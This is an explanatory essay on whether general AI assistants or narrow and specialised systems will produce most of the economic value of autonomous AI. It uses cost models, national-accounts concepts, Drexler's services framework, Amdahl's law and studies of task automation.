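# Will most of the economic value of autonomous AI come from general assistants or from narrow systems?

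## What is being compared, and what counts as economic value?

Autonomous AI is software that carries out work with little human supervision. Trading firms were using such software to buy and sell shares long before ChatGPT. Newer systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. These systems can take an instruction in ordinary English, work out the steps and use a computer to carry them out.

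Companies sell autonomous AI in two main forms. A general assistant takes on whatever work its user describes, from booking a trip to repairing a database. A narrow system does one job, such as trading, planning delivery routes, driving a car or answering a shop's customers. Investors, economists and AI researchers disagree about which form will produce most of the economic value. The answer also matters to people who work on AI safety, because they have to decide which systems to examine most closely.

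Two people can agree on every fact about a product and still disagree about whether its value should count toward general assistants or narrow systems. A bank's customer-service agent does one job, but it may run on the same model that someone else uses to draft a novel. "Value" is also ambiguous. It can mean a company's sales, its profits or the benefit to people who pay nothing, and these measures can lead to different answers.

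### Generality and autonomy

Generality is the range of work a system can do. Autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each step. The two are easy to run together, because the most talked-about AI products of recent years have gained both at once, but every combination exists:

| | One kind of task | Many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides what to do with the output** | A navigation app that suggests a route | A chatbot that only answers questions |
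| **The system acts by itself** | A trading algorithm that places orders | A general agent that edits files, sends email and books travel |

The dispute over autonomous AI is about the bottom row, but much of the money and benefit that people credit to "AI agents" belongs in the top row.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score autonomy and generality on separate scales from zero to five. They give a Waymo robotaxi a four for autonomy, because it does all of its own driving under certain conditions, and a two for generality, because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, gets a three on both when it has tools such as a web browser. These scores are two researchers' judgement, and language models have improved a great deal since. Still, the robotaxi shows that a system can be highly autonomous without being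 very general.

Some researchers tie autonomy more closely to generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of competing definitions, describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI becomes more general. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, so the developer can raise or lower autonomy without changing the model. Morris and colleagues are probably right about the trend, since few people would leave a weak model alone with open-ended work. But the design-based definition is more useful for counting revenue, because a company can sell the same model both as an adviser and as an agent, and the revenue from each belongs in a different row of the table.

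The rows of the table are less distinct than they look. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy, or how much a system can change its surroundings, as separate from autonomy. They illustrate it by contrasting an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. A program that places real orders but needs a person to approve each one would have efficacy but little autonomy. The table combines efficacy with autonomy because products that earn money by acting alone need both.

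### Three categories, and the cases that strain them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. It defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform "a variety of tasks" and does not specialise in a single function or domain. It contrasts this with narrow AI, which does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess.

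Bengio and colleagues' definition of general-purpose AI covers both models and systems. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with the other parts that a user needs. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters. The distinction matters because, as they point out, one company can build a customer-service chatbot on top of another company's general-purpose AI. That chatbot is a narrow product built on a general model, so it doesn't fit a two-way split between general and narrow AI.

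The comparison is clearer with three categories. A *general assistant* can answer questions and carry out open-ended instructions across many kinds of work. A *specialised product* is sold for one kind of work but runs on a general-purpose model, like the chatbot just described. A *narrow system* runs on a model or algorithm built for one kind of task. Route planners and most trading algorithms are examples.

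General-purpose models clearly underlie many products sold under other companies' names, though how much of the market falls in the middle category is a question for later. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Thirteen of the 30 are tools for automating business workflows. The index can't settle how narrow systems compare with general ones because its entry rules exclude agents that work in only one domain.

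Staufer and colleagues also had to decide how their entry rules applied to coding agents. They included Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a tool for programmers, because it can do general-purpose work by writing and running code. They left out GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool. Their test was what a product can do in practice, regardless of how it is advertised. By that test, a coding agent that can also sort an accountant's invoices and draft the monthly report is a general assistant, even if every customer bought it to write software, while a version that can only access a code repository is a specialised product. A vendor could therefore move its agent between the two categories with a software update, without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point about their own scores, noting that new tools or a new setting can change what kind of agent a model is.

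A robotaxi is an easier case today. It is a narrow system and one of the most autonomous on the market, but it might not stay narrow in the relevant sense. Bengio and colleagues already list several robotics models as general-purpose AI. If a company adapted one of them to drive a taxi, the taxi would become a specialised product built on general-purpose AI, though it would look the same to passengers.

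The word "general" has a broad meaning in the same list. The list includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks, like finding where a drug binds or designing new peptides. That criterion is reasonable for choosing which models belong in a report on frontier AI, but it is a poor way to sort economic value, since AlphaFold 3 can't answer a customer or plan a delivery. Compared with a general assistant, it is a narrow system with several uses inside one science.

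The hardest case is a general assistant that calls a narrow tool. Developers routinely surround a model with extra software, known as scaffolding. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a calculator that helps a model with mathematics. Suppose a dispatcher asks an assistant to arrange tomorrow's deliveries. The assistant reads the orders from an inbox, sends the addresses to a route optimiser, and books the vans. One could credit the assistant and the optimiser each with the saving that would be lost without it, but if the job needs both, each gets credit for the whole saving and the shares add up to 200%. No accounting rule removes this problem. The practical course is to count the product that the customer pays for, record the tool separately where it has its own price, and accept that some value is joint.

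### Five measures of value

Revenue is what a seller takes in, and profit is what remains after all of its costs. Value added lies between the two. It is revenue minus the goods and services that a business buys from others and uses up. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles America's national accounts, a kayak maker's value added is its revenue from kayak sales minus the cost of fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. The maker pays an employee and some taxes out of that and keeps the rest as profit.

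Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the sum of the value added by every industry. BEA's *Chapter 2: Fundamental Concepts* (2019) defines it as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. A deployment's contribution to GDP is therefore the change it makes to that total. Adding up revenues would overstate GDP because it would count a kayak's fibreglass twice, once when the kayak maker buys it and again in the price of the kayak.

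Consumer surplus is the gap between the most a buyer would pay for something and its actual price. GDP mostly excludes it, even though it can be nearly all of the benefit of a free product.

Two other terms are broader than these measures. Value created is the total benefit of a deployment to everyone, after its costs. Value captured is the part that a given party keeps as profit or savings, which can be a very small share even for the inventors of a highly valuable technology.

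In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American chatbot users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From how often people refused each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, compared with roughly $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for the main developers. A later update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, with all of the growth since March coming from new users.

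One reason to be careful with that figure is that the offers were hypothetical. Another is that a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total, since the median user would have given up the tools for about $11. The estimate could also be too low, because 12% of respondents turned down $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that. A bigger problem for the present question is that 83% of respondents used the tools to look things up, far more than named any other use. Much of this surplus probably comes from chatbots that answer, in the top row of the table, so it is weak evidence about the value of agents that act. The survey also didn't ask about the AI inside other products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that respondents may not have had customer-service chatbots or AI search results in mind. Comparing this surplus with the revenue of narrow systems would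 bias the result towards general assistants.

Revenue can also understate value. If a parcel company writes its own route planner, the planner earns no revenue because nobody buys it. The national accounts do include it as software produced for the firm's own use, but BEA values such output at the market price of similar products or at what it cost to make. The fuel savings appear only as a higher margin in the parcel business, where no statistician could isolate them. Any ranking by AI sales will therefore leave out narrow systems like this one, however much they are worth to their owners.

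A trading algorithm can make large profits while adding little to GDP. Commissions and fees count as payment for a service, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis excludes capital gains because a change in the price of an existing asset isn't production. If a fund's algorithm buys shares a moment before they rise, the fund gains and the seller misses out on the same amount. Society gains only to the extent that the trading makes prices more accurate or shares easier to trade, and that gain could be a small fraction of the profit. So a trading system could make far more profit than a free chatbot while creating far less value.

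### One hundred dollars in customer service

An invented example shows how the categories and the measures interact. A retailer saves $100 in wages by using a customer-service agent, for which it pays a vendor $30. The vendor spends $10 on its own staff and pays $12 to the developer of the general-purpose model that the agent runs on. The developer spends $5 on computing for inference.

| | Saves or takes in | Pays to the next company | Other costs | Keeps |
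|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $100 | $30 | $0 | $70 |
| Vendor of the agent | $30 | $12 | $10 | $8 |
| Model developer | $12 | $0 | $5 | $7 |

The $100 saving cost $15 in staff and computing, so the value created is $85. The last column shows who captured it. Most went to the retailer, which would not appear on any list of AI companies.

The whole $100 counts as narrow if we sort by product, because the agent only does customer service, and as general if we sort by model, because the agent runs on a general-purpose model. Both classifications are correct, so this agent isn't evidence against either way of sorting.

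Adding up revenue causes a separate error. The vendor's $30 and the developer's $12 make $42, but the retailer spent only $30. The sum counts the developer's $12 twice because the vendor's $30 already includes it. Adding up value added avoids this, with $18 for the vendor, $7 for the developer and $5 for the computing supplier, for a total of $30.

GDP might not change at first, because the economy's final output stays the same if the retailer sells the same goods at the same prices. Wages have fallen by $100, the retailer's profit has risen by $70, and $30 has gone to the companies behind the agent. GDP grows when the former call staff produce something else. The $85 also depends on those workers finding equally good work and on customers getting equally good service. If the workers stay unemployed, the retailer's saving is largely a transfer from them.

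Real accounts have the same difficulties, because AI developers record sales through cloud providers differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that when a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, records only its own share of some such sales, which Semafor reported in April 2026 can be as little as 20 cents on the dollar. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the sale. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would fall by only 6% to 10% if it recorded just its own share, but that is still enough to distort a total that adds developers' revenue to cloud providers' revenue.

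Differences in scope distort comparisons far more. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compared widely cited estimates of the AI market in 2025 and found that the largest was 40 times the smallest. The smallest included only what American businesses knowingly spent on generative AI. The largest included the full price of any product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter added $1,200. Dubach also had to subtract billions of dollars of resold services to avoid counting the same sale under two companies. A claim that one form of AI "earns more" means little unless it specifies what it counts and how it treats resales.

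The question of whether most of the value will come from general assistants or from narrow systems therefore divides into three questions. In each, "most" means more than half in a given year, and only systems that act with little supervision count.

1. By product sold: does most of the value created come through general assistants, or through products that do one kind of work, whatever model they run on? The customer-service agent counts for the products that do one kind of work.
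2. By underlying model: does most of the value created come from systems that run on general-purpose models, or from systems whose models somebody built for one kind of task? The same agent counts for general-purpose models.
3. By who profits: who captures the largest part of the value, and is it more than half? The candidates are the developers of general-purpose models, the vendors of specialised products, the owners of narrow systems, and the businesses and people who use any of them. In the invented example it is the user, with $70 of the $85.

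## Why might narrow systems and specialised products capture most of the value?

A hospital that wants its scans read and a shop that wants its returns processed each need one kind of result repeatedly, and neither benefits from software that can also do unrelated tasks. The basic case for specialisation is that such buyers will choose a system built or tuned for the one job each needs done if it does that job better, or about as well for less money. This assumes that most paid work comes as tasks someone can define in advance, which is plausible. It also assumes that a separate system for each task is worth the cost of setting it up, for which the evidence is more mixed.

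### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The fullest early version of the case is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected a growing collection of AI services that together could do anything a single superhuman agent could. He was writing for people who worried about superhuman AI, many of whom pictured one agent that would improve itself until it could do everything.

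Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A service can perform a narrow task and still require broad knowledge. His main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

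The collection is "comprehensive" because one of its services is developing new services. If a city wanted software to schedule its snowploughs and none existed, development services in Drexler's model would design, train, test and release it. The finished scheduler would not contain the development services that built it. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence without any single system needing to have it.

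Drexler had several reasons to expect this. AI was already divided this way in 2018, with separate networks for recognising faces and for classifying images. Software engineers had long built complex programs from modules that they could test and replace one at a time. Many fields also have little in common, so he saw little benefit in merging the daily work of organic chemistry and financial management. He also cited a 2017 translation model containing thousands of small "expert" networks, which learned to specialise in different aspects of text without being assigned to them. That example is weaker support than it looks, because the experts were all part of one model.

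He thought a general agent would add little because people value AI for its services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every skill. If the collection can supply each service and develop any that is missing, a general agent adds nothing. It would also be harder to build, since its developers would have to put every skill, and the ability to learn new ones, into a single opaque system.

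Drexler's argument was about agents that modify themselves and pursue their own goals, which differ from the general assistants companies now sell. Developers train these assistants centrally and release them in fixed versions, much as he expected them to do with services. The remaining difference is that assistants are broader than his services, and on this point his argument assumes that finding and connecting the right services takes little effort. He proposed representing tasks and services as points in a shared mathematical space so that a program could match each task to the nearest service. Still, a customer whose job involves an inbox, a spreadsheet and a booking site might pay extra for one system that handles all three.

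### Finite capacity and the "no free lunch" theorem

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a general system can't do every job as well as a specialist. If it could, the choice between them would come down to price and convenience. The paper's co-authors include Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks.

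Their main argument is that a system with finite energy has less to spend on each task as the number of tasks grows, and with infinitely many tasks the share of each falls to zero. They add that training one network on several tasks can hurt performance, an effect called "negative transfer", because the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its parameters in conflicting directions. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, whose architecture and training were designed for predicting protein structures and which made dramatic gains on that problem. They doubt that a system expected to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

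An argument about infinitely many tasks doesn't carry over directly to the actual economy, where people pay for a large but finite number of tasks and developers have different budgets. Suppose a specialist firm spends $5 million on one task while a general developer spends $1 billion on a hundred tasks. The general developer is spending $10 million per task, twice as much as the specialist, before counting any benefit from applying what it learns on one task to another. Finite capacity favours the specialist when budgets are similar, or when the general developer has neglected the task.

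Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, the result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. In its best-known version, every learner has the same average score across all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen some examples labelled yes or no and must guess the labels of three more. There are eight ways to label those three. Whatever the learner guesses, one of the eight agrees with all three guesses, three agree with two of the guesses, three agree with one and one agrees with none. The average score is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%, which is also what a learner would average by guessing at random.

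Averaged over all possible labellings, a specialist is no better than a generalist, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour either. The larger problem is that this average treats every labelling as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how odd that is with the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

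Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that real data are far from meeting this assumption. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Patterns are extremely rare among all possible data, but real datasets compress very well. At most about one string of bits in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself.

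Goldblum and colleagues also found that real datasets from different fields share some of this structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the entries into images, and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rates on new data. Their built-in preference for simple patterns was useful even on data they weren't designed for.

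*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains a stronger form of the theorem that doesn't depend on averaging. Every learner, including any general-purpose model, fails on some task at which another learner succeeds. But this doesn't imply that anyone would pay for that task, or that the better learner is narrower. The paper also observes that one can always build a second machine that learns every pattern the first could learn, plus one that it missed, which makes the second machine broader than the first.

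All of these theorems compare learning algorithms, but buyers compare finished systems, and the same algorithm can produce a general assistant in one training run and a specialist in another. The theorems therefore add very little to the case. Negative transfer is a better argument, but how much it matters is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and that a broad system could match a specialist by routing work to specialised parts of itself. They also recommend that AI first acquire generic knowledge and then adapt quickly to each task, which sounds more like a specialised product on a general-purpose model than like a narrow system.

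### The cost of one accepted result

A specialised system can win customers by being much cheaper, even if it is slightly worse. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected cost of one correct answer by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs 10 cents and half of all attempts succeed, a correct answer costs 20 cents on average.

Autonomous work has two further costs. Someone or something has to check the results, and some errors get past the check. Adding both gives:

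**cost of one accepted result = (r + k) / p + u × L**

Here *r* is the cost of running the system once and *k* is the cost of checking its output. The success rate *p* is the share of attempts that pass the check. A share *u* of the results that pass are still wrong, and each causes an average loss of *L*.

Suppose an insurer wants AI to sort incoming claims. It can rent a large general-purpose model or train a small one for the job.

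| | Small specialised model | Large general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per attempt (*r*) | 0.5¢ | 3.6¢ |
| Checking cost per attempt (*k*) | 4¢ | 4¢ |
| Success rate (*p*) | 90% | 95% |
| **(r + k) / p** | **5¢** | **8¢** |
| Accepted results that are wrong (*u*) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Loss from each undetected error (*L*) | $2 | $2 |
| **u × L** | **2¢** | **1¢** |
| **Cost of one accepted result** | **7¢** | **9¢** |

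The numbers are invented, but the running costs are realistic. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), an agent cost 3.5 to 4.1 cents per task on a large model and less than a cent on a small one. The sevenfold gap also appears in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), where a 4-billion-parameter model cost 5 cents per million tokens (word fragments) and a 32-billion-parameter one cost 36 cents.

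The small model is seven times cheaper to run but only 22% cheaper per accepted claim, because checking costs the same for both models and the small one makes more mistakes. If the insurer spends $60,000 on data, training and testing, saving 2 cents a claim would recover that money after 3 million claims, or a year at 8,200 claims a day. A small broker would never process enough claims to recover it.

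This conclusion is fragile. If an undetected error costs more than $6, the general model is cheaper at any volume. If the provider halves the running cost of the general model, the saving shrinks to about a tenth of a cent and the break-even point rises to 57 million claims. That second possibility should worry anyone who builds a specialised model, because Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Small models get cheaper as well, but further cuts to their running cost save less. Even if this one cost nothing to run, an accepted claim would still cost 6.4 cents.

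The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that fails on a confusing claim will probably fail on it again. A sensible insurer would buy both kinds of system, try the small model on every claim, and send the tenth whose results are rejected to the large one. The average cost would be 7.2 cents if the large model handles those claims as well as the rest.

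Sorting a claim is a single short step, and the calculation changes when an agent has to take many steps in a row. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, start from the simple case in which one wrong step ruins the whole task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time then completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, while a model that is right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. If the weaker model uses a tenth of the energy per step, its advantage per completed task falls from ten times to about four. The advantage disappears at a length of

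**ln(resource ratio) / ln(reliability ratio) = ln(10) / ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 56 steps**

Siraj and Barbati then ran 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on two artificial tasks. On the task of keeping a running total of an order for 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used about a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. These models had no special training for the tasks. Such training should make a small model more reliable at each step, so it would still use less energy than a larger one on somewhat longer tasks, but Siraj and Barbati didn't measure how much longer.

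### Small models inside agents

Developers can also avoid long tasks by splitting them into short ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, is based on this idea. It starts from the premise that most agents use only a small part of what their model can do. The prompts and surrounding software restrict the model to a few kinds of request, such as classifying a message or filling in the inputs for another program, and the model handles these thousands of times with little variation.

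Nvidia researchers estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, takes a few hours on a graphics processor and perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which an agent's own logs can supply. A developer would record the agent's calls to the large model, remove private data, group similar calls and fine-tune a small model for each group. The large model would still handle open conversation and difficult reasoning.

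The paper leaves one objection unresolved. A provider of a large model can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers, while a company with its own small model pays for the hardware even when nobody is using it. Suppose the 0.5 cents per attempt in the insurance example assumes a machine that is always busy. If the machine is busy only a tenth of the time, each attempt costs about 5 cents, more than with the general model.

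Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tried the idea on a working home-automation system that makes five kinds of call to a language model: identifying what the user wants, classifying the request, choosing which devices to operate, planning longer automations and writing code for them. They compared seven local models with two that Anthropic hosts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On four of the five kinds of call, the best all-round local model was statistically indistinguishable from both Claude models. It did worse at writing code, scoring 80% to Sonnet's 100%.

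They then ran the whole system and had a person judge the results. Excluding three cases that hit limitations outside the models, the system succeeded in 39 of 43 cases when Sonnet handled everything. It did equally well when Sonnet only planned and wrote code, with 28% as much spending on hosted models. With no hosted model, it succeeded in 35 cases.

That is good evidence for mixing models, with some reservations. The spending figure leaves out the local machine and its electricity. The two models were "indistinguishable" partly because the sample was small. On device commands, Sonnet was the successful model in all five cases where only one of the two succeeded. Cheap models can also fail in ways that an average score hides. When users asked for a device that the building didn't have, one small model operated a different device 87% of the time.

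Small models do much worse when they have to run a whole job. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 729 business tasks. Agents that worked through a web browser succeeded 68.9% of the time with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 25.0% with a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model and 34.8% with a 27-billion-parameter one. Handing the job to a team of small models is not enough either. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) found that for models under 10 billion parameters, a single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams of agents added overhead for little gain. The savings in the home-automation system came from ordinary software in which the type of each call was set before it was made.

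### Many services from one model

The local models in the home-automation test came from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, which are general-purpose models. An insurer that fine-tunes one of them to sort claims has a specialised product built on a general model. This combination is the largest gap in Drexler's forecast. He mentioned that developers might fine-tune a network trained for a similar task, but he expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across the full range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. His report came out shortly before GPT-2, and within a few years developers were routinely training one model on text from almost every field and adapting it to what customers wanted.

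Training a system from scratch for every task is wasteful. Suppose each separate system costs $50 million to train, while a general-purpose model costs $1 billion plus $1 million for each task it has to learn. The general model is cheaper from the 21st task onwards, and for a hundred tasks it costs $1.1 billion, against $5 billion for separate systems. With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others slowly, whereas a shared model makes many tasks cheap to automate at about the same time. The few firms that can afford to train the shared model then supply everyone else.

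Training from scratch still makes sense for some narrow work. Trading and route planning depend more on numbers than on language, so a model trained on internet text has less of a head start. In *ZeroHero* (2026), language agents with fewer than 10 million parameters sometimes succeeded more often than models of up to 30 billion parameters. The small agents were trained from scratch, but on demonstrations from those larger models.

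Much of Drexler's prediction still holds. Companies sell AI as a large and growing range of services, and developers keep training separate from use. Specialisation also still makes economic sense, though for a different reason from the one he emphasised. A company that uses a general-purpose model for one task millions of times has good reason to replace it with a smaller model. The case for specialisation is therefore still strong where work is short, repetitive and easy to check, if we classify value by the product sold. But much of the same evidence favours general systems if we classify value by the underlying model.

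A product's lower cost also doesn't guarantee its seller a profit. If any competent firm can fine-tune an open-weight model to sort claims for $60,000, rivals will copy a successful product and push its price down towards its cost, and the insurers will keep most of the saving. To capture much of the value, the seller needs something rivals can't easily get, such as years of private claims data.

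## Why might general assistants capture most of the value?

In an early discussion on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, one commenter held that specialised AIs would always be more competitive than general ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. His argument holds even if a specialist is better at every task, because most jobs consist of several tasks and somebody has to connect them.

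### Amdahl's law

Suppose a process takes one hour and a machine does a share *f* of it. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, its part takes *f/s* of an hour, while the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

**1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

If a person's part takes half of the time, *f* is 0.5. A machine that is ten times faster then makes the whole process 1.8 times faster, and one that is a hundred times faster makes it 1.98 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the speed.

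A dispatcher might spend 50 minutes every morning reading orders, phoning drivers and booking vans, and another 10 minutes waiting for a route optimiser. Even an instant optimiser would save only those 10 minutes. An assistant that did the dispatcher's part in five minutes would cut the hour to 15 minutes using the old optimiser, and would have no reason to work out the routes itself. Amdahl's law is therefore a reason to replace the person who operates the narrow tools, but not the tools themselves. Likewise, if most of the cost of a delivery plan is the dispatcher's wage, cheaper routing software hardly changes the total.

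The law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people often give a faster tool more to do. A chemist might spend half an hour setting up a computer search for possible drugs and half an hour waiting for it to run. With a machine 100 times faster, the chemist could screen 100 times as many molecules in the same hour, which might be worth far more than the chemist's half hour of setup. The case for replacing the operator is stronger when extra machine work has little use, as when a planner already has the best routes for tomorrow.

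### Tools and agents

Gwern developed the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in response to a proposal for making AI safer. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested building AI as a "tool" that works out the best action and shows it to a person, instead of an "agent" that carries the action out. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

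Gwern thinks tools will lose in the market because people want results more than advice. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double its speed, and a rival without an overseer will beat it to the trade. People can also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

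Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to think. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game had reached. An agent can also always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

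Gwern's argument is about autonomy, which narrow systems can also have. A trading algorithm, a chess engine and AlphaGo each do one thing, and a narrow program displaced the chess players. The argument therefore supports general assistants only if the person's share of the work is too varied for a narrow system. The dispatcher's share is that varied, but if somebody only approves trades, the firm can let the algorithm place its own orders.

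The short proof has a counterpart for generality. An assistant that can call a route optimiser plans routes at least as well as the optimiser, apart from the cost of the call. But because the assistant does this by using the optimiser, the optimiser's owner can still charge for the service.

### Fixed costs and the long tail of tasks

Amdahl's law applies within one job. A separate argument for general assistants starts from the number of different jobs in an economy. The earlier comparison between one shared model and many separate ones has a simple general form. If a separate system costs *F* for each task, and a general system costs *G* once plus a smaller amount *a* to fit it to each task, the general system is cheaper when the number of tasks, *n*, satisfies

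**n > G / (F − a)**

This compares the cost of automating every task on a list, but nobody will build a separate system for a task worth less than *F*. Once the general system exists, it is worth using on any task worth more than *a*. Tasks worth between *a* and *F* will therefore be done either by the general system or by people. If there are enough of these tasks, their combined value could exceed that of the few large tasks that narrow systems compete for.

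*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for *F* in computer vision, such as systems that inspect products or read scans. Its engineering costs come from a case study of a six-month project, which cost $1.765 million up front and $242,840 a year to maintain. It also considers a bare-bones project with free data, free computing and a small team, at $165,000 up front and $122,840 a year. Over five years, at the paper's discount rate of 5%, the totals are about $2.9 million and $720,000. If each narrow system cost $2.9 million, a general system that cost $1 billion to build and $100,000 to fit to each task would be cheaper overall once it handled at least 358 tasks.

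Their example of a task in the tail is checking ingredients for spoilage at a small bakery. Checking food takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each could save roughly $14,000 a year, or $64,000 over five years, by automating it. Even the bare-bones system would cost more than it saved. An assistant that could do the checks through a cheap camera, with a few hundred dollars of setup, would compete only with bakers doing the checks themselves.

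Many firms, like the bakery, would spend more on their own vision system than it would save them. Svanberg and colleagues found that if each firm needed its own system, the tasks worth automating would account for only 23% of the pay for vision tasks, or 49% under the bare-bones cost assumptions. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. These estimates assume that firms adapt an existing vision model. Training one from scratch would cost more, so even fewer tasks would be worth automating.

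The tail is much smaller if firms can share a system. In the same study, 88% of the pay was worth automating if a single system could do each task for the whole American economy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with newer data and a model that allowed for partial automation. Its figures were 10.8% for separate firms, 96.7% for systems shared across an industry group and 99.6% for the whole economy. Most of the tail is therefore common tasks at small firms, which a specialist vendor could also reach. If installing the bare-bones system cost $14,000 per bakery, each bakery would have up to $50,000 of savings left to pay for the system itself, and 15 bakeries would cover its cost.

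Fixed costs alone also don't rule out a specialist system for every standard task in the economy. Li and colleagues count 18,796 tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what workers do. By a rough calculation, one bare-bones system for each task would cost about $14 billion over five years, and one full-cost system for each would cost about $54 billion before data and computing. Large technology companies could afford either. These figures surely understate the true cost, since an agent that negotiates contracts is harder to build than a program that spots rotten fruit. The catalogue's entries are also broad. For a light-truck driver, "Inspect motor vehicles" covers about 20 separate checks, from the oil level to the washer fluid.

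Specialist systems are limited because they are hard to share across tasks and customers. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, although O*NET puts both under one heading. Vendors also have to find and persuade each customer, and Svanberg and colleagues cite a 20% close rate for business software sales. A bakery that already pays for a general assistant can use it for ingredient checks without hearing from another salesperson, so long as somebody there thinks to ask. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the vision research, predicts that automation will slow after the large tasks are automated, until business models change or costs fall a lot. General assistants could plausibly change business models and lower costs that much.

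Scale also affects how autonomous a system is. High accuracy is expensive, so in estimates by Li and colleagues, a firm building its own system usually stops at one that helps a worker. Full automation accounts for only 2.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. When the whole economy shares the cost, it is worth improving the system until it no longer needs the worker, and full automation rises to 95.8%. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage across vision tasks to scale. The provider with the most users for a task, whether a generalist or an industry specialist, can best afford to make the system work alone.

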